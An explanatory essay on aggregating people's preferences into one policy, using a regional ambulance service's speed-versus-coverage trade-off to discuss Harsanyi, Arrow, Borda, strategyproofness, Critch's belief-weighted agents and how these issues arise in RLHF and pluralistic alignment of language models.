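For the ambulance service, the consumer question is how quickly a resident wants a crew to reach her own home. A city resident answering it has no reason to care about remote coverage, so her w would be close to 1. The citizen question is how the region should share its crews. This is the right question for setting w, because w determines what happens to other people. The consumer question can still show what each group needs.

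Citizens may try to sound generous, and their answers can also lead to double counting. If city residents raise the weight on coverage out of concern for remote callers, and remote callers raise it for their own sake, an analyst who adds the two counts the same benefit twice. Asking everyone to judge on behalf of the whole region reduces this problem, but people may still favour their own group without noticing.

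The philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. This removes the temptation to favor their own position. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) applied the idea to choosing a principle for an AI assistant, in five studies with 2,508 people.

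In one version, each participant joined a group of four players who gathered wood from separate fields, some thick with trees and others sparse. Participants chose which of two principles an AI assistant would follow. It could work mainly in the dense fields, which produced the most wood in total, or help the players who were worst off. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and the rest did not.

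People behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off. Neither their attitudes to risk nor their politics adequately explained this, although the chance of ending up with a sparse field gave them a reason to be cautious. They mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and were more likely to stand by it later, when they knew their position and had a selfish reason to switch.

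This is encouraging evidence that the veil changes how people reason, although the stakes were small and participants had only two principles to choose from. The council could similarly ask residents to choose a policy as if they were about to be randomly assigned a home in the region. If 15 homes in 100 are remote, a resident who thinks only of her own odds will probably favour speed, while one who wants to protect whoever is worst off will favour coverage. Residents could therefore still disagree, even without knowing whether their own home would be remote.

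The veil also hides people's positions without settling who belongs to the group. The wood-gathering game had four players because the researchers designed it that way. A resident behind the council's veil could turn out to live in the city or in a remote village, but could turn out to be someone born in 50 years only if the council had already decided to include future residents.

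## Combining many people's weights into one policy

Once the council has decided whose weights count, it has to use them to choose one policy. Suppose three residents have answered the survey. Maya and Nick each give speed a weight, w, of 0.50, and Olive, who lives in a remote district, gives it 0.15. The table scores each policy on the Pareto front by each resident's weights.

| Policy | Maya | Nick | Olive | Sum | Lowest |
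|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 55 | 30.5 | 140.5 | 30.5 |
| B | **65** | **65** | 58 | 188 | **58** |
| C | 57.5 | 57.5 | 62.75 | 177.75 | 57.5 |
| D | 55 | 55 | **79.5** | **189.5** | 55 |

Averaging the three weights gives 0.383, just below the switch point of 0.389, so the council runs D. Treating the scores as utilities and adding them also selects D, by 189.5 to 188. The two methods have to agree because the sum of the scores is three times the score at the average weight, so an analyst who averages weights is adding up utilities, even if unintentionally.

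A majority vote selects B, which Maya and Nick like best. The worst-off rule picks the policy with the highest score for its least satisfied resident. It also selects B, because Olive's 58 under B is higher than Maya's and Nick's 55 under D. "Worst off" here means the resident whose judgement the policy fits least, who may not be the caller who waits longest for an ambulance.

The residents could also vote by ranking the policies. Under the Borda rule, a policy gets three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, and tied policies share their points. B gets 7 points, C 6, D 4 and A 1. C comes second because nobody dislikes it much, although no weighted sum would select it.

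If the service can mix policies, there are infinitely many options, so nobody can rank them one by one. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) adapts voting rules to this case by measuring volumes in the space of possible policies. Analysts calculate the chance that a resident likes a randomly drawn policy less than a given one, instead of counting the options the resident likes less. This avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, but the result then depends on which other policies are possible, including bad ones that nobody would choose.

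### How a scaling convention picks the policy

Moving from B to D gives Olive 21.5 more points and Maya and Nick 10 fewer each. D has the highest total by only 1.5 points, and adding the points assumes that a point means the same for all three people.

Each resident's two weights add up to 1, but analysts could just as well scale them to length one by dividing both by the square root of the sum of their squares. Maya's and Nick's weights become 0.707 and 0.707, and Olive's become 0.174 and 0.985. This changes nobody's ranking of the policies, but the average now gives a w of 0.398, which selects B. The new scale multiplies Maya's and Nick's utilities by 1.41 and Olive's by only 1.16, so her preferences count for less.

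Other conventions are possible too:

| What the analysts make equal for everyone | Combined w | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two weights | 0.383 | D |
| Length of the weight vector | 0.398 | B |
| Value of a point of coverage | 0.420 | B |
| Value of a point of speed | 0.281 | D |
| Gap between a resident's best and worst policies | 0.468 | B |

The choice under the worst-off rule also depends on how the weights are scaled. With weights of length one, the lowest score is 67.2 under B and 77.8 under D, so the choice under this rule changes from B to D, while the choice by sum changes from D to B.

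The two scalings are equivalent for each person separately, but not for an average across people. Zilberstein and colleagues, who averaged heart transplant weights that added up to 1, nonetheless treat them as equivalent. They also defend the average as maximising welfare, which is true only if the chosen scale makes people's utilities comparable.

A scaling convention therefore needs a moral defence. Making the weights add up to 1 could express the idea that everyone has the same amount of concern to divide between speed and coverage. Equalising the gap between best and worst gives everyone a similar say, but it treats Maya's 10-point gap as equal to Olive's 49-point gap, even if Olive cares more about the outcome. Equalising lengths is geometrically convenient, but it is hard to think of a moral reason for it. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and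 AI Alignment* that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a normative decision, and that following people's collective preferences moves the moral questions elsewhere without answering them.

Multiplying the utilities instead of adding them keeps the choice from depending on the scale each person uses. The product, called Nash welfare, is 245,050 for B and about 240,488 for D. Doubling all of Olive's scores would double both products and leave B ahead. But adding 100 points to every score would make D the winner, so the council would still have to justify where it sets zero.

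### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It has three premises:

- Each resident follows expected utility theory, valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The planner, here the council, also follows expected utility theory.
- If every resident is indifferent between two prospects, the planner is indifferent too. This is a form of the Pareto principle.

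It follows that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the residents' utilities, plus a constant. By the Pareto premise, only the residents' utilities can affect the planner's. A coin toss between two outcomes gives everyone, including the planner, the average of their utilities from those outcomes. So the formula that turns the residents' utilities into the planner's must preserve averages, and only a weighted sum plus a constant does that. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied correct proofs.

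The worst-off rule conflicts with the second premise. If the council drew lots, with a 7/9 chance of B and a 2/9 chance of D, all three residents would have an expected utility of about 62.8. The worst-off rule, applied to expected utilities, would rate this lottery above both B (58) and D (55), but an expected utility maximiser never rates a lottery above its best outcome.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that Harsanyi's theorem rests on a premise that ignores fairness. Suppose two equally needy districts want the only spare ambulance. Harsanyi's planner sees no difference between tossing a coin and giving the ambulance to one district, but many people would find the coin toss fairer. This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a complete account of fairness. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves, however, that small violations of the theorem's Pareto premise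 still lead to rules close to a weighted sum.

Someone who accepts all three premises still has to choose the weights on people. In the panel, D beats B only if one of Olive's points counts more than 20/21.5 (about 0.93) times as much as one of Maya's or Nick's. The theorem gives no way to find how much Olive's points should count relative to theirs. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that comparisons between people enter Harsanyi's formula through the weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights by adding conditions, but equal weights have a definite meaning only on a particular scale.

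Harsanyi also proposed a forerunner of Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anybody. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts this with Rawls's view that people behind the veil would protect the worst off. In the panel, the expected utility is 63.2 under D and 62.7 under B, so Harsanyi's chooser picks D. Rawls's chooser picks B to protect the worst off. The thought experiment doesn't supply the missing scale, because the chooser must already know how being Olive under D compares with being Maya under D.

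### Arrow's theorem and voting

An analyst who sees no way to compare utilities between people can use only their rankings. Kenneth Arrow, who later co-chaired the NOAA panel on contingent valuation, proved that this has a price. With at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a ranking for society while meeting all of these conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
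- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No dictator: no single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose one resident ranks the policies A, B, D, another ranks them B, D, A, and another D, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to D, and two prefer D to A. Whichever policy the council picks, a majority would rather have a different one.

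This can't happen in the panel, or in any group with an odd number of members who all judge two objectives by a weighted sum. For any two policies on the front, people with a w above the switch point prefer the faster one and people below it prefer the other, so the majority always agrees with the person whose w is in the middle. Nobody who uses a weighted sum could rank the policies D, A, B, for example, because preferring D to A requires a w below 0.50 and preferring A to B requires one above 0.70. Arrow's theorem covers rules that must work for every set of rankings, and many sets can't occur here. Adding a third objective, such as cost, would remove this guarantee.

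The Borda rule always produces a ranking, but it breaks the independence condition. Suppose the engineers add four near-copies of D that everyone thinks are slightly worse than D. Each copy gives D three more points, one from each resident, but gives B only two, because Olive prefers the copy to B. D started three points behind B, so it now wins by one, although nobody has changed their mind about B and D.

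*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), shows that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, has the same weakness. Raters say which of two answers is better, and engineers fit a score to each answer with the logit formula that choice experiments use. If raters disagree and every answer can have its own score, the scores put the answers in Borda order. Near-copies are common because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Fitting one logit to everyone's choices is therefore a voting rule as well as a measurement, including in a choice experiment that pools its respondents.

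Pooling can also go wrong when the score has to be a weighted sum of an option's features, as in most choice experiments. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that the fitted scores can then rank one option above another that every rater prefers. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

Pooled choices can also hide how strongly people feel. If each person compares only B and D, an even split could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal camps feel strongly. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart under mild conditions. The council should therefore keep each resident's answers linked, because it needs to know how preferences vary before it can apply a rule like the worst-off rule.

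Amartya Sen showed that allowing comparisons between people is another way to avoid Arrow's result. But it brings back the problem of choosing a scale.

### Exaggerating to win

If the council averages reported weights, Maya has a reason to lie. She prefers B, and by reporting 0.52 instead of 0.50 she raises the average to 0.39, which selects it. Olive can restore D by reporting 0.10. If they all try to anticipate each other's reports, the average will reflect their guesses as well as their values. They can also exaggerate too much to benefit. If Maya and Nick both report 1 while Olive is honest, the average rises to 0.717 and selects A, which Maya and Nick like no better than D.

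A method is strategyproof if nobody can expect a better result, by their own standards, from misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this definition to people who train AI systems by labelling answers and adds a weaker version that permits a small incentive to lie.

With two objectives and weighted sums, the council can make its method strategyproof by using the median weight, which is 0.50 here and selects B. The median would stay at 0.50 if Olive, who already has the lowest w, reported 0, or if Maya reported 0.90. The median also avoids the scaling problem, because every scaling convention puts residents in the same order from least to most concerned with speed.

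However, the median does not reflect how far Olive's weight is from the other two. It therefore protects remote districts no better than majority rule does, so the council would still need to set a minimum level of coverage. With more objectives, there may be no single person in the middle. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, when people can rank the options in any order, every voting rule with three or more possible winners either lets one person always decide the outcome or sometimes rewards lying.

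Another remedy, from economics, is to charge people for the effect of their votes on others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines a similar quantity for AI training, the change in other people's welfare when the developer includes one person's data. Without Olive, the council would choose B. Including her changes the policy to D, which lowers Maya's and Nick's welfare by 10 points each, so she would owe 20 points for a gain of 21.5. Maya would no longer benefit from lying, because her lie would lower Nick and Olive's combined welfare by 11.5 points, and she would owe that much for a gain of 10. But people can't pay in points of utility, and if they pay in money, rich residents can afford to exaggerate.

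In a survey of 1,000 people, one respondent can move the average w by at most 0.001, so the danger comes mainly from organised groups or people with large voting shares, such as the staff in the food-donation study.

### When people disagree about the facts

So far the residents have disagreed only about values. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, studied what happens when parties who share an agent also make different predictions. In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

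Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this plan, so splitting the cake is not Pareto-optimal by their own expectations. But a robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot carry out the plan. With equal weights, it always splits the cake, and with a weight above two-thirds on either person, it gives that person the whole cake whatever its colour.

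*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves that a Pareto-optimal agent must judge each party's utility by that party's own beliefs and multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights become 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, a ratio of nine to one. If they had shared the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor and the ratio would have stayed the same. Harsanyi's fixed weights are therefore the special case in which all parties share the same beliefs.

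The rule can have unpleasant results in public decisions. Suppose representatives of the city (w = 0.8) and the remote districts (w = 0.2) start with equal influence, which gives a combined w of 0.5 and selects B. Each month, the city's representatives put the chance that fuel prices will rise at 80 per cent, and the remote districts' representatives put it at 40 per cent. Prices then rise three months in a row. Each rise doubles the city's influence relative to the remote districts', so the ratio reaches eight to one. This raises the combined w to 0.733, and the service switches to A. Remote coverage falls from 55 to 20 because some representatives misjudged fuel prices.

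Critch studies such agents because people are more likely to share a system that each of them expects to benefit from. Two nations that can't agree on a joint AI system might race to build their own, leaving less time for safety. But in an interview with Filan (2020), Critch says the result is not a recommendation, because it trades fairness for cooperation and penalises people who were mistaken when they signed up. Critch hopes the parties will share information first, which would leave them less to bet on. The parties would have reasons to misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they could do alone, and the 2017 paper leaves that problem open.

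Other critics reject the premise that the agent should satisfy everyone's expectations. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) argues that unanimous preferences have no moral force when people hold them for conflicting reasons. Alice and Bob both want the bet, but only because each thinks the other is wrong about the colour. Whoever is right, the bet gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, whereas splitting the cake gives them a total of 40.

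Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, would apply the Pareto principle only to choices on which people's beliefs agree. Society can then use fixed weights on utilities and a weighted average of people's probabilities. If that average makes red and green equally likely, the bet is worth 15 to each person and the robot splits the cake. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, point out that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. They require at least one belief that would justify the choice for everybody if they all shared it. No such belief supports the cake bet, since Alice needs the chance of red to be above two-thirds and Bob needs it to be below one-third.

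One can fairly defend Critch's rule for Alice and Bob, or for two companies with good lawyers, by arguing that informed adults may make whatever bets they like. That defense is weak for an ambulance service, because residents who answered a survey about speed and coverage never agreed to stake their influence on a forecast. The council should use the best available forecast for everyone and keep the weights on people fixed.

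### Letting each user choose

Some AI researchers avoid the problem by not choosing a single policy. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims. A system can present the range of views people hold, follow whichever perspective a user specifies, or give each answer as often as people in some population do. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into one can still be useful when a system has to choose an action.

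They also warn that a good match to the average can hide large errors. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large group favour a proposal. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the overall figure of 50 per cent. Reporting only a council's average w can hide the same kind of error.

A steerable system follows the perspective its user chooses. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained versions of a language model at several weights on two objectives, so that each user can pick a compromise. Users don't need this choice for some pairs of objectives. In one data set, human ratings of helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in only 3 per cent of cases, and training improved both at every weight. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77 per cent of cases, and the weight mattered for that pair. In another data set,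 rated by an AI model, conflict rates did not predict the results, partly because long and repetitive answers distorted the scores.

Developers can't train a separate model for every possible weight, so Tsoi and Dönmez also tried using the nearest trained model or blending two neighbouring ones. Both methods helped, but neither consistently matched a model trained at the desired weight. The experiments used small, older models and one training run for each setting, so newer systems may do better. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) finds that training a model towards a single viewpoint makes it worse at adopting others when asked. Developers who want a steerable system therefore can't simply train it on an average and add the choice of weights later.

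Letting each user choose how long answers should be is clearly better than averaging their preferences. If Maya wants short answers and Olive wants long ones, both can have what they want, and no one has to compare their utilities. There may still be reasons to limit personalisation, since Halpern and colleagues note that a fully personalised system could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

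The approach fails when the effects fall on other people. Maya can't have policy B while Olive has policy D, because the same crews serve both of them. The region could let the city and the remote districts each run their own service, but someone would first have to decide how many crews each gets, which is much the same trade-off. One of Tsoi and Dönmez's dials runs between helpfulness and harmlessness, and a user who turns it all the way to helpfulness may get instructions for hurting someone who had no say in the setting.

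Developers can require a minimum level of harmlessness, much as speed limits restrict the owner of a self-driving car. But users and the people they might harm will want different minimums, and the developer can't set a separate one for each of them.
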